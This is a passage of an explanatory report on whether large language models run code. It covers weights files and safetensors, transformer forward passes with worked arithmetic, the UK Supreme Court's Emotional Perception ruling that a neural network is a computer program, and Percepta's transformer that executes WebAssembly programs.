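# Do Large Language Models Run Code, and What Does It Mean to Say They Are Capable of Something?

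## What a language model file contains and what happens when it runs

A large language model is a computer system that continues text. For any passage, it calculates how probable each possible next word is. Software then picks one of those words, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots write their answers this way. The model actually works with *tokens*, which are usually a little smaller than words. A token can be a short word such as "is" or a fragment such as "cious".

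Two models of the same design differ only in a long list of numbers called *weights* (or "parameters"). The weights start as random values, which produce gibberish. Sanderson and Sun explain in *Large Language Models explained briefly* (2024) that training then adjusts them repeatedly, so that for each example text the true next word becomes slightly more probable and the others slightly less. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), equates a trained model with one particular setting of those values.

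People draw very different conclusions from this. Some hold that such a system only computes likely text and never executes a program. Others hold that the numbers amount to a program, or that a model can carry out programs that a user pastes into the conversation. Much of the disagreement arises because people don't specify whether they mean the file, the mathematical recipe, the ordinary software, or the process that lasts as long as the answer takes.

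### The weights file

On disk, a model is mostly one or a few files holding named arrays of numbers. These arrays are large, so the files are too. At two bytes per number, a common choice, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes.

Whether such a file also contains code depends on its format. For years, PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, saved files in the "pickle" format by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from the company that hosts most openly shared models, describes a pickle as a stack of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. One of these instructions makes the program call a function. In the guide's demonstration, the file holds a harmless sentence and an inserted instruction that runs a line of Python. Loading the file displays a taunt on the screen before returning the sentence. An attacker could insert any other command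 instead.

Hugging Face designed a second format, safetensors, to rule this out, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. A safetensors file has a short text header that lists the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the file contains no executable content, so loading it cannot run arbitrary code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run arbitrary code.

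The code in a pickle file matters a good deal for security but has little bearing on the dispute, because it runs when someone loads the file and plays no part in predicting text. A pickle and a safetensors file can hold identical weights and produce identical answers. If a language model contains a program in some more interesting sense, that program has to be in the weights.

### From text to the next token

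A model's *architecture* is the fixed sequence of mathematical operations that use its weights. The weights alone do not specify these operations. Nearly all large language models use some variant of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The *inference software* is the ordinary program that loads the weights and carries out the architecture's operations on a chip. A *forward pass* is one run of the whole calculation, from the tokens so far to a score for every possible next token.

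Descriptions of transformers are often loose, a complaint that led Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, to write the operations out as pseudocode. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose basic plan later models share, a forward pass goes like this:

1. The software replaces each token with an ID number and uses the ID to look up a column of weights. It adds a second column that stands for the token's position in the text. Each token is now a vector, a list of numbers.
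2. In the *attention* step, the software multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value". It compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, and mixes in their values in proportion to the match. In this way the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence.
3. Two more weight matrices, with a simple nonlinear function between them, rework each vector separately.
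4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer of the network. Each layer has its own weights.
5. It multiplies the last token's vector by a final weight matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This yields one score per token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of them all.

A forward pass outputs only a list of probabilities. The *generation loop* produces text by running a forward pass, using the probabilities to choose a token, adding that token to the input, and repeating. The loop stops at a set length or when it chooses a special end token. Phuong and Hutter describe the GPT architecture, its training and this loop in a total of fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode.

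### A worked example

Take a model small enough to work by hand. Its vocabulary has three tokens, "red", "green" and "blue", and its vectors have two entries where a real model's have thousands. Suppose the layers have processed the text so far and the vector for the last token, the *hidden vector*, is (1, 2). The final weight matrix has the rows (0, 1) for red, (1, 0) for green and (2, −1) for blue. To score a token, multiply its row by the hidden vector entry by entry and add up:

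- red: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2
- green: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1
- blue: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0

Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.665 for red, 0.245 for green and 0.090 for blue.

To choose a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It picks red if the number is below 0.665, green if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and blue otherwise. If the number is 0.71, it picks green, even though red was more likely. The software then adds "green" to the text and runs the forward pass again. The new input produces a different hidden vector. If that vector is (2, 0), the same three rows give scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the probability of blue rises from 0.090 to 0.867.

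The draw has a setting of its own, the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the probabilities as they stand. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales, which in the first round would have raised red from 0.665 to 0.867. At zero it always takes the top token. All the randomness enters here, outside the forward pass, a point that Berzanskis, in *Executable Language*, makes by comparing the core of a language model to the sine function: the same input always gives the same output. (Real systems depart from this slightly, because different chips and levels of precision round numbers differently.)

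| Item | In the example | While the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | rows (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) | constant |
| Architecture | multiply, add, exponentiate, divide | constant |
| Inference software | the program that does the arithmetic, draws a token and appends it | constant; this is the conventional code |
| Hidden vector | (1, 2), then (2, 0) | new at every forward pass |
| Scores and probabilities | 2, 1, 0, then 0, 2, 4, with their probabilities | new at every forward pass |
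| Text so far | now ends in "green" | grows by one token per round |

The table also shows why a chatbot seems to remember a conversation. The software feeds the whole conversation back into the model at every turn, so the continuity comes from the text, and the weights don't change between messages. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the software usually keeps them in a cache, which grows with the text.

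The two "constant" entries at the top have exceptions. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes *test-time training*, a research method that updates some layers in the last quarter of the network while the model reads a long input. The sequence of operations can also vary. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, surveyed "looped" transformers in September 2026. One of them, Nanbeige4.2-3B, sends its vectors through the same 22 layers twice. In another design, Mixture-of-Recursions, a small trained component determines how many times to repeat a group of layers for each token, which a programmer would recognise as a loop whose length depends on the data. The simple picture holds for most purposes, but "the same fixed steps every time" describes common designs and could change.

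Conventional code makes up very little of a language model by size. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote a deliberately tiny C program that runs GPT-2. By his count, the matrix arithmetic takes about 1,000 bytes, the neural network layers 300, the transformer itself 600, and splitting text into tokens, loading files and handling input and output another 1,200, for a total of roughly 3,100 bytes. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each. Whatever GPT-2 has of English grammar or facts about France is in these weights, not in the C program.

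### Program or data

Computers do not separate programs from data in a way that would let us classify a model's weights as one or the other. According to introductory course notes from the University of Virginia, numbers, characters and instructions are all bytes in memory, distinguished only by how they are used. The chip treats bytes as instructions if it jumps to their address, and treats the same bytes as a number if it sends them to the adder.

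The distinction between programs and data is even less clear with an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. Most people who run Python use one. The textbook chapter Composing Programs' *Interpreters for Languages with Combination* has students build one for a small calculator language, starting by representing expressions as data that their own program can operate on. The notes *SICP Study*, on a classic programming textbook, quote a more general description of an interpreter as a machine that takes a description of another machine as input and then imitates it. So a Python script can be correctly described both as data that the interpreter reads and as a program that a person wrote. Compiled programs can also be treated as data. A word processor on a disk is a long list of numbers, and software copies it to another disk just as it would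 copy a photograph.

Whether something is a program therefore depends on the level of description. At the level of the chip, the instructions come from the inference software, and the weights are numbers that those instructions multiply. One level up, the inference software looks like a general-purpose machine, and the weights determine which model it behaves as. For instance, in the small example, changing a single weight in blue's row from −1 to 1 raises blue's first-round score from 0 to 4 and its probability from 0.090 to 0.844. The software stays the same, but a programmer could have got the same result by editing its code.

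### "Only data" and "the numbers are a program"

In *Is an AI Model Software?* (January 2026), Santora, an engineering technician, makes a careful case that a weights file is only data. Santora defines software as a sequence of instructions that a processor can execute, with branches, loops and calls. A weights file has none of these. It supplies values for a calculation whose method is defined elsewhere. Santora also offers a test, which is to replace the inference software or the chip without changing the file. Speed, memory use and even the numerical results can change, so Santora concludes that the executable logic must be in the part that was replaced. The pseudocode from Phuong and Hutter fits this view well, since its forward pass takes the weights as an input alongside the text.

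The argument is sound about the chip, but applied to every level it would also imply that a Python script is not a program, since a script runs faster or slower under a different interpreter. Peter Koves, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that programs in Haskell or in pure SQL, the database language, have no explicit loops or branches either. Santora later added a note to the article conceding that weights might count as logic in another form, since they do what "if" and "else" do in ordinary software.

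The best-known statement of the opposite claim is Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Olah works on reverse-engineering neural networks, which he treats as closely similar to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's binary file, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the changing vectors to the contents of memory. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he adds that a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) had already described training as compilation, with the dataset as source code and the finished network as the binary. Some researchers now build systems this way. In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), one network turns a written description of a task into a small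 block of weights, and a second, fixed network applies that block to inputs. The paper calls the block a program and the fixed network its interpreter.

Vocabulary of this kind proves little by itself. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, checking a result from MIT, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write out the weights of a small network that plays the arcade game Breakout, with no training and no tools. They then gave the weights to two language models, which could study the numbers but not run the network, and asked for equivalent Python. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, so "the numbers are a program" is close to literally true of this network. Its logic was simple. It predicted the column where the ball would land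 and moved the paddle there.

We can't assume the same is true of ChatGPT. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original MIT network were nonzero, and its units behaved like on/off switches. A trained network uses nearly all of its weights, at small values, and is far harder to read. Goworek and colleagues also tried Astra on recognising handwritten digits, a task with no short set of rules behind it. Its hand-written networks were right about 50% of the time, against 97% for a trained network of the same shape. So weights can hold a program in a strong sense of the word, but the Breakout result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces weights that do.

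Authors often switch between describing a model as instructions and describing it as numbers. *Wasted large language models* (2026), a paper on the environmental life cycle of models, says that models are software because they contain low-level instructions for a computer, then in the next sentence calls them "in essence a set of numbers". A safetensors file does hold a set of numbers, but it contains instructions only if one describes the model at a higher level and counts its weights as instructions.

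### Four questions in one

"Does a language model run code?" can mean any of these:

1. Does a computer run code when the model answers?
2. Is the trained network itself a program?
3. Can the model carry out a program that someone gives it?
4. Can the model cause a program to run somewhere else?

The four questions can have different answers for the same system. For example, a user might paste ten lines of Python into a chatbot that is connected to nothing else and ask what the code prints. The first question is about the machinery in the data centre. The second is about how to classify the weights, which the UK Supreme Court has had to decide in a patent case, using a legal definition of a program. The third is about whether anything that happens between the prompt and the reply counts as working through the ten lines rather than guessing their result. The answer to the fourth is clearly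 no here, but it would be yes if the surrounding software treated certain pieces of the model's text as instructions to run a tool. Saying that the model "only computes likely text" describes how the reply is produced, and is compatible with answering yes to all four questions.

Whenever a deployed model answers, a computer runs code, because each token in the reply takes a forward pass, which the inference software carries out on a chip. This happens even when the reply is a poem, so it isn't evidence that the chip has executed the user's ten lines of Python. The inference software turns the script into token IDs and does the same kind of multiplication as it does for any other text. The model file computes nothing until someone loads its weights into software that can use them.

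## Whether a trained network is a program: the UK Supreme Court's answer

On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program. The case concerned a patent application for music recommendations, and the applicant had argued for years that a neural network is not a computer program. Briggs and Leggatt (2026) gave the court's reasons in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents*, and the other three justices agreed with them.

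### The invention and the rule

Emotional Perception AI wanted to patent a way of finding songs that feel like one the listener enjoys, whatever the genre. Its network takes only measurable properties of a track, such as tempo, tone and rhythm, and turns them into a vector. Tracks with nearby vectors should evoke similar feelings.

Training uses pairs of tracks that people have described in words. A separate language-processing network turns the two descriptions into vectors, and the distance between these vectors measures how different the tracks feel. The music network produces its own two vectors from the tracks' physical properties. Suppose the description vectors are 0.2 apart and the physical vectors are 0.9 apart. The error is 0.7, so the training software adjusts the music network's weights to bring its two vectors slightly closer. After many such pairs, the company freezes the weights.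 The system can then produce a vector for a new track without any description, find tracks with nearby vectors in a database and send one to the listener.

The European Patent Convention, which the UK Patents Act 1977 follows, lists mathematical methods and "programs for computers" among the things that do not count as inventions, but excludes them only to the extent that an application relates to them "as such". The company therefore had a reason to deny that its network was a program, which the Comptroller General of Patents, who heads the UK patent office, had a reason to assert.

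Unlike a language model, the music network outputs a position on a map of music, with no scores for a next token and no generation loop. Lords Briggs and Leggatt also limited their conclusion to networks "of the kind with which this appeal is concerned". Their reasoning is still relevant to language models, because it rests on layers of arithmetic and weights that stay constant after training, which both kinds of network have, and not on what the output numbers represent. The judges never discussed attention, in which the mixing proportions depend on the input, but the software calculates those proportions using constant weights and a fixed formula. A court would probably need a new reason to treat language models differently.

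### Three earlier decisions

Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the patent office, refused the application in June 2022. He reasoned that a programmer defines the problem and the training method, and that training then builds a model within those limits. He considered this still just computer programming. By this reasoning, the program is mainly the training instructions, though elsewhere in his decision Thorpe seemed to treat the whole system as the program.

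The company appealed to the High Court, where Mann (2023), in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, found that nobody had clearly identified the computer or the program. After the hearing he asked both sides to do so in writing. The Comptroller's barrister replied that a network built directly from electronic parts is a computer but has no relevant program. Mann supposed that this was because such hardware applies weights learned in its own training and follows no instructions that a human laid down in advance. He saw no reason to treat a network differently when an ordinary computer simulates it in software, so he held that the simulated network was not a program either. Eight days later the patent office announced an immediate change to its practice, in UKIPO's *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)*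 (2023).

Mann relied heavily on the barrister's concession and chose not to examine whether the concession was correct. He also treated whether there are instructions and who wrote them as the same question, although a machine can follow instructions that no human wrote.

In the Court of Appeal, the Comptroller's lawyers argued for the first time that the weights are the program. Birss (2024), in *Comptroller-General of Patents v Emotional Perception AI*, accepted this, and two other judges agreed with him. He defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. Loading different weights into the same machine changes how it processes information, so he concluded that the weights are instructions. He also noted that engineers can train one machine and copy its weights into another with the same layout, which will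 then behave the same way without being trained.

Birss rejected each of the company's attempts to narrow the definition of a program. He thought it didn't matter that no human wrote the weights, because humans don't usually write machine code either. They write in a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates that into instructions for the chip. A program also doesn't have to be changeable, since nobody can alter the one in a washing machine's chip. Finally, he thought it irrelevant that the weights are not a series of "if-then" statements.

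Mann had quoted four dictionary definitions of a computer program, and Birss relied on the same four to reach the opposite result. The definitions mostly describe a program as a set of instructions, which leaves open what an instruction is. According to *No Country for New Laws*, a commentary by the patent attorney firm EIP, Birss asked in court whether there was "magic" in the word. The firm also points out that he called the network a computer and its weights the program, but never explained how a network differs from its own weights.

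### The Supreme Court's definition

Lords Briggs and Leggatt agreed with the Court of Appeal that the exclusion applies to neural networks, but for different reasons. They thought Birss's definition of a computer was too broad, because ovens, smoke detectors and jukeboxes also process information. In their view, computers differ in that people use them to perform computations. They also considered the company's definition too narrow, because it required a central processing unit that executes a sequence of logical instructions. Engineers used analogue computers before digital ones and are now building quantum computers, and the judges saw no reason to tie a treaty to whichever technology is common at the time. They therefore defined a program broadly, as a set of instructions for a computer of any kind to follow to manipulate data in a desired way.

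The Supreme Court then asked what kind of thing a neural network is. It rejected the lower courts' distinction between "hardware" networks, meaning physical boxes of electronics, and software that imitates them. The same network can run on an ordinary computer, on chips designed for neural networks, or on chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The layout, weights and outputs are the same in each case, so the network is something abstract and not identical to any of these machines. The physical machine is the computer, and the network is the set of instructions it follows.

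This remains true if a manufacturer builds the frozen weights permanently into a circuit. The Court of Appeal held in an earlier case, *Gale's Application*, that a program is still a program when fixed in read-only memory. It also makes no difference that a machine produced the weights, or that nobody could have foreseen them. The instructions have to determine what the computer does with the data, but nobody has to be able to predict the result. For example, someone can write a program to find the millionth prime number without knowing what that number is.

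### In the weights or in the whole network

Birss treated the weights as the program, but the Supreme Court held that the program is the entire network. This includes the number of layers, the connections between neurons, and the *activation function*, a formula that each neuron applies to its total before passing the result on.

A single neuron shows why these matter. Suppose it multiplies the inputs 3 and 1 by the weights 2 and −4 respectively, adds the results, and then adds a bias of 1. The bias is a learned number that engineers usually count among the weights. The total is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−4) + 1 = 3. A common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so the neuron outputs 3.

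- Change the weight −4 to −8, and the total is −1 and the output 0. This is the kind of change that Birss had in mind.
- Keep the original weights but use a different activation function, the sigmoid, which squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1. The output is now about 0.95.
- Keep the original weights and function but swap the connections, so that the neuron receives 1 and 3. The total is −9 and the output 0.

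In the last two cases, the weights are the same as in the original, but the outputs differ. If a program is whatever makes the machine process data in one way rather than another, the weights are only part of the program.

The distinction also affects how to describe a downloaded language model. A safetensors file contains the weights, but the activation function and the order of operations are in a configuration file and the code that builds the model. If Birss is right, the weights file is a program and the rest belongs to the machine that runs it, which resembles Olah's comparison of weights to a compiled binary. On the Supreme Court's view, the file lacks an essential part of the program, even though it contains most of it by size.

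The two courts' reasoning is nonetheless similar. Briggs and Leggatt expressly agreed with Birss's reasons for counting the weights as instructions, and said the same reasons apply to every other element of the network. Their account also fills the gap EIP noticed, because it distinguishes the network, which includes the architecture, from the weights alone.

### Why the application survived

The law excludes programs only "as such", so the finding that the network is a program did not by itself defeat the application. For almost twenty years UK courts had followed a 2006 case, *Aerotel*, by asking what the inventor had really added to human knowledge and whether that addition was technical. Birss had applied this test and rejected the patent because he thought a song is worth recommending for its aesthetic quality, which is not a technical matter.

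The Supreme Court abandoned *Aerotel* and adopted the European Patent Office's approach, under which a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any hardware. The judges called this a "very low hurdle". The company's claims were not to a program "as such" because a neural network needs some kind of computer to run on, and the claims also include a database, a communications network and a user's device.

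The company still had no patent, because the Supreme Court sent its application back to the hearing officer. The officer first had to set aside any features that contribute nothing to the invention's technical character, then decide whether the remaining features were new and involved an inventive step. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO*, written by patent attorneys who watched the new hearing, reports that the company presented its training objective as the technical contribution. The patent office asked whether a similar network would count as technical if a bank used it to decide on loans.

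The new test may change few outcomes. One reader commented below Corcoran's article, *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice*, that applications which used to fail as excluded subject matter may now fail for lack of an inventive step, and that the applicant gets no patent either way. Corcoran calls the proceedings a test case and expects further appeals if the hearing officer refuses the application again.

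### Weights as data

Two professional bodies that intervened in the case, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and the IP Federation, argued that weights are data. They compared a neural network to a mathematical function, which maps each input to an output. They said that whether engineers implement the function in software or in a dedicated machine, the device uses the weights in its calculations and does not follow them as instructions. The legal scholar Hannah Yee-Fen Lim had made a similar argument. A summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2025) attributes the Court of Appeal's decision to a misunderstanding of how neural networks work.

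The Supreme Court agreed that a network is abstract and is not a machine, but it did not accept that the weights are only data. Still, the interveners' objection exposes a weakness in the Court of Appeal's reasoning. If every number that changes a machine's behaviour is an instruction, hardly anything counts as data. For example, changing the tax rate in a payroll program from 20% to 25% makes the computer process every employee's pay differently, but nobody would call the number 25 a program.

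GPT-2's weights are more like a program than a tax rate is, but the difference is one of degree. A payroll program without its tax rate is still recognisably a payroll program, because someone has written out the whole procedure and left one number blank. GPT-2 without its weights is Carlini's three kilobytes of C, which produces nothing useful. But this difference doesn't give us a sharp line, and Birss's definition doesn't allow for degrees.

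The Supreme Court's version avoids the problem, because the payroll procedure and the tax rate together are obviously a program. Its conclusion is also less surprising, because Santora, who places the executable logic in the inference software, could agree that this logic and the weights together make a program and still call the weights data. The disagreement is sharper over a network built into a circuit, where there is no inference software to contain the logic. Briggs and Leggatt would still say that the machine follows a program.

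The absence of branches and loops is a weaker objection, since programs in Haskell and pure SQL have no explicit ones either. The neuron in the example even does something like branching, since it passes on a positive total and otherwise outputs 0. The company went further and claimed that even when an ordinary computer runs a network, no series of instructions is stored or executed anywhere in the system. The judges replied that this must be wrong, because an ordinary computer can only operate by executing coded instructions.

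### Training as compiling

Both appeal courts mentioned compilers, but only to show that a machine can produce a program. Karpathy went further in *Software 2.0* and compared training to compiling a dataset into a network. On that view, the people who collect, label and clean the data are doing the programming. In 2022, Thorpe similarly called the choice of a training method and objective a programming activity.

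The comparison accurately describes how developers spend their time, but a dataset determines less about the result than source code does. Source code specifies what the compiled program should do with every input it covers, so if the program does something else, we can say the compiler has a bug. A dataset gives the right answers only for its own examples. Two teams could train the same architecture on the same pairs of songs, starting from different random weights. They would end up with different final weights and perhaps different recommendations for a new song, and we couldn't call either network a mistranslation of the data.

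Briggs and Leggatt pointed out that the initial network and the training data wholly determine the trained weights. This is true in principle, but determining a result is different from specifying it. The starting order of a deck of cards and the dealer's hand movements determine the order after shuffling, but nobody thinks the dealer specified that order.

In *Gale*, Lord Justice Nicholls wrote that a program is either a sequence of instructions for a processor or something that can be translated into one unambiguously. A finished network meets this test because its architecture and weights determine which calculations the processor should do, but a dataset does not, because it is compatible with many different networks. So Karpathy's comparison of a trained network to a binary works better than his comparison of a dataset to source code.

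### Models as mathematics

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman considers machine learning models to be mathematical objects. On his view, when we explain why a model gives a particular output for a particular input, we are explaining a piece of mathematics rather than tracing causes.

Patent law could also treat a trained network as a mathematical method, since these are on the same list of exclusions as programs. The patent examiner objected to the application on both grounds, according to the patent attorney firm Keltie. Thorpe described a neural network as an abstract model that applies a series of mathematical operations to a numerical input. The Supreme Court quoted his description with approval and concluded that a neural network is a program. Birss had remarked that if the weights were not a program, it was hard to see why they would not be a mathematical method, in which case the company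 would have lost anyway.

A neural network can be both a mathematical object and a program. It is a mathematical fact that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One program could find this sum by adding the numbers one at a time, and another by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both programs are abstract and can be studied mathematically. A neural network is more like one of these programs than like the fact about the sum, because it consists of particular operations in a particular order, and a different network could compute the same function by other steps.

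Buijsman's view is still useful for correcting the idea that a model file "does" things. A mathematical object uses no electricity, and the causes are all in the physical machine, which is also what Briggs and Leggatt call the computer.

### What a legal definition can settle

The judgment settles how UK patent examiners should classify a neural network, whatever hardware it runs on, but the judges were interpreting one phrase in a patent treaty. A court applying a copyright or product liability statute could have good reasons to define a program differently. The judges favoured a broad definition partly so that the treaty would keep up with new technology, which is a sensible way to read a treaty but isn't evidence about how neural networks work.

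We also learn very little about any particular network from this definition. Briggs and Leggatt wrote that even an untrained network's structure provides "instructions". An untrained language model might well count as a program, since it consists of definite operations on data, even though it produces gibberish. To find out whether a trained network has learned a recognisable procedure, such as a method for adding numbers, researchers have to examine its weights and the calculations it performs. A program also can't necessarily run other programs, which takes an interpreter or something like one. The software in a pocket calculator, for example, is a program by the Supreme Court's definition but can't run Python.

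## A program interpreter built into a transformer's weights

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta published *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), which describes a transformer that can run other programs. The transformer's weights encode an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that web browsers can run and that programmers can translate C programs into. The transformer takes a program as input tokens and runs it without calling an outside tool. As it runs the program, it generates, token by token, an *execution trace*, which is a record of the program's state after each step.

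The network is very small, with seven layers and vectors of 36 entries. Each layer has 18 attention *heads*, which are parallel copies of the attention step with their own weight matrices. Each head's queries and keys have only two entries. Going by the code Tzamos printed, the layers hold about 63,500 weights, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. The network continues records of running programs and wasn't trained on English, so it isn't a language model in the usual sense, despite the post's title.

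### Earlier programs in weights

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) surveys much of the earlier work on putting programs into transformers. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights, to give researchers who study how networks work internally some examples they already understood. ALTA, a 2025 compiler by Shaw and colleagues, adds loops and produces a kind of transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. These tools normally produce a separate network for each program, so a network compiled to sort lists can do nothing else.

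The looped transformer was closer to a general-purpose computer. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) calculated one set of weights and put the program in the input, which they compared to a punchcard holding both instructions and memory. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction and updates the memory, and its output becomes the next input. According to Turkcan, the network had ten layers and supported one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction is enough for any computation, but even simple programs become very long.

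Theorists had also proved that transformers can carry out any algorithm in principle. Tzamos objects that in such results, one simple operation on a real machine can take many steps on the simulated one. His network uses at most five tokens per instruction and generates them in the usual way, adding to a text it can't go back and edit.

### Adding 3 and 5

Tzamos's example is a program that adds 3 and 5. WebAssembly programs keep their working numbers on a *stack*, a pile where instructions put numbers on the top or take them off.

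| Instruction | Effect | What the network produces |
|---|---|---|
| i32.const 3 | puts 3 on the stack | 03 00 00 00, depth +1 |
| i32.const 5 | puts 5 on top of it | 05 00 00 00, depth +1 |
| i32.add | takes both off, puts their sum on | 08 00 00 00, depth −1 |
| output | reports the top number | out(08) |

A halt token ends the trace. The four pairs of digits are the four bytes of a number, with the smallest part first. (The real trace also has two more fields per line, which Tzamos doesn't define.)

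The network's only memory is the text so far, so it has to work out everything from that, including which instruction comes next. It does this with running sums. If every earlier entry has the same key, they all match a query equally well, and attention returns the plain average of their values. Multiplying that average by the number of entries gives the sum. After the third instruction, the changes in stack depth are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying by three gives 1, so the stack holds one number.

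The position in the program is another running sum. An ordinary instruction adds 1, and a jump adds the distance jumped, which is negative when the program jumps back to repeat instructions. After two instructions the sum is 2, so the network fetches instruction 2, which is the addition (counting from 0). The stack depth is also 2, so the network fetches the latest values at stack positions 1 and 2, which are 3 and 5. The remaining weights add them to get 8.

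The network implements the addition program under this report's definition because its states depend on one another in the same order as the program's steps. If someone changed the 05 in the trace to 06 before the third instruction, the network would look up 3 and 6 and produce 09. Nothing in a network that had only memorised "3 + 5 = 8" would make it produce 09.

### Memory as a best match

The network fetches values using attention, which ordinarily blends information from many earlier tokens. Reading a memory cell requires a single, unblended value, so Percepta uses *hard-max* attention, which returns the value with the highest score. If several values tie, it averages them.

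The keys and queries have to be arranged so that the right cell always wins. Give cell number *j* the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and look up cell *i* with the query (*i*, 1). Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives the score:

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

The squared difference on the right is zero when *j* equals *i* and positive otherwise, so the score is highest at the cell we want. For *i* = 3, the scores for cells 1 to 4 are 5, 8, 9 and 8.

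A copy of Tzamos's post in a public code repository gives the key's second entry as *j*², without the minus sign. This can't be right, because the scores would be 7, 16, 27 and 40, and every lookup would return the last cell. The text beside the formula calls the term a penalty, which only makes sense with the minus sign. An independent reconstruction, austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, also includes the minus sign.

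With these scores, ordinary softmax attention would give cell 3 only 57% of the attention and cells 2 and 4 about 21% each. Multiplying all the scores by 10 first, as Turkcan does in Loom, raises cell 3's share to 99.99%. A transformer with softmax can therefore get very close to an exact lookup if its weights are large enough.

The first of two remaining practical problems is that programs overwrite their memory. If a program stores 4 in cell 3 and later stores 7 there, both entries have the same key, and averaging them gives 5.5. The printed formula doesn't deal with this, although Tzamos describes the lookup as returning the most recent value. One fix is to add a bonus to the key for each later entry, small enough that it never outweighs the gap of 1 between neighbouring cells. *llm provable computer*, another project based on Percepta's idea, keeps a separate history for each address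 and picks the latest entry.

The other problem is rounding. The common 32-bit number format represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, which is 4,096 squared. Beyond a few thousand cells, rounding can therefore erase the gap of 1, so the designer has to use more precise numbers or a different scheme. Turkcan stores everything as −1 or +1 and uses the last of Loom's eight layers to reset drifted values to exactly −1 or +1.

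The post's strongest claim is that if the compiled program is correct, the transformer will execute it correctly. Testing can't establish this. Mohsenvand (2026) proves in *Sketchpad* that when each step of a computation can read the earlier steps, as it can here, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct results at every length. Percepta's guarantee therefore has to come from reasoning about how the weights work, and it holds only as long as the arithmetic is precise enough.

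### Where the speed comes from

An ordinary transformer compares each new query with every earlier key, so the millionth token requires a million comparisons per attention head. The total work grows with the square of the sequence length, which would make a program that runs for millions of steps too slow to be practical.

When keys have two entries, the software can find the best match without checking every key. Each key is a point on a flat sheet, a query is a direction, and the best match is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always on the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The software can store the hull's points in order, and the score rises to a single peak and then falls as you go around them. So the software can check a point in the middle, see which way the score is rising, discard the other half, and repeat.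 Finding the best of a million points this way takes about 20 comparisons.

In Percepta's scheme, all the memory keys lie on one curve and are all on the hull, so the hull doesn't reduce the number of points to search. The austegard.com reconstruction makes this point and attributes the gain to the single peak. Its lookup was 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries.

The ordered list and the search are part of the inference software, not the weights, and a plain scan would find the same best match more slowly. Tzamos describes the network as a completely standard PyTorch transformer. That description fits the layout of the layers, but the standard attention function in the printed code uses softmax, while the text describes hard-max. According to the page for a similar third-party model, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, users need custom code for the forward pass.

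Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the network executes at least 6,000 instructions per second. The same processor could run WebAssembly directly at hundreds of millions of instructions per second or more, so the network is fast only compared with other transformers.

In the main demonstration, Percepta compiled a conventional Sudoku solver and had the network execute it. The network solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, and Tzamos reports 100% accuracy on hard puzzles. That accuracy comes from the solver, because the network executes whatever program it is given and would have produced wrong answers with a faulty one.

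The result counts against one common explanation of why language models struggle with Sudoku, that they can't take back a mistake once they have written it. This network never deletes a token either. When the solver tries a digit and runs into a contradiction, it records a different digit later in the trace, and later lookups find the new one. This method requires room for a very long trace.

### Trained or calculated

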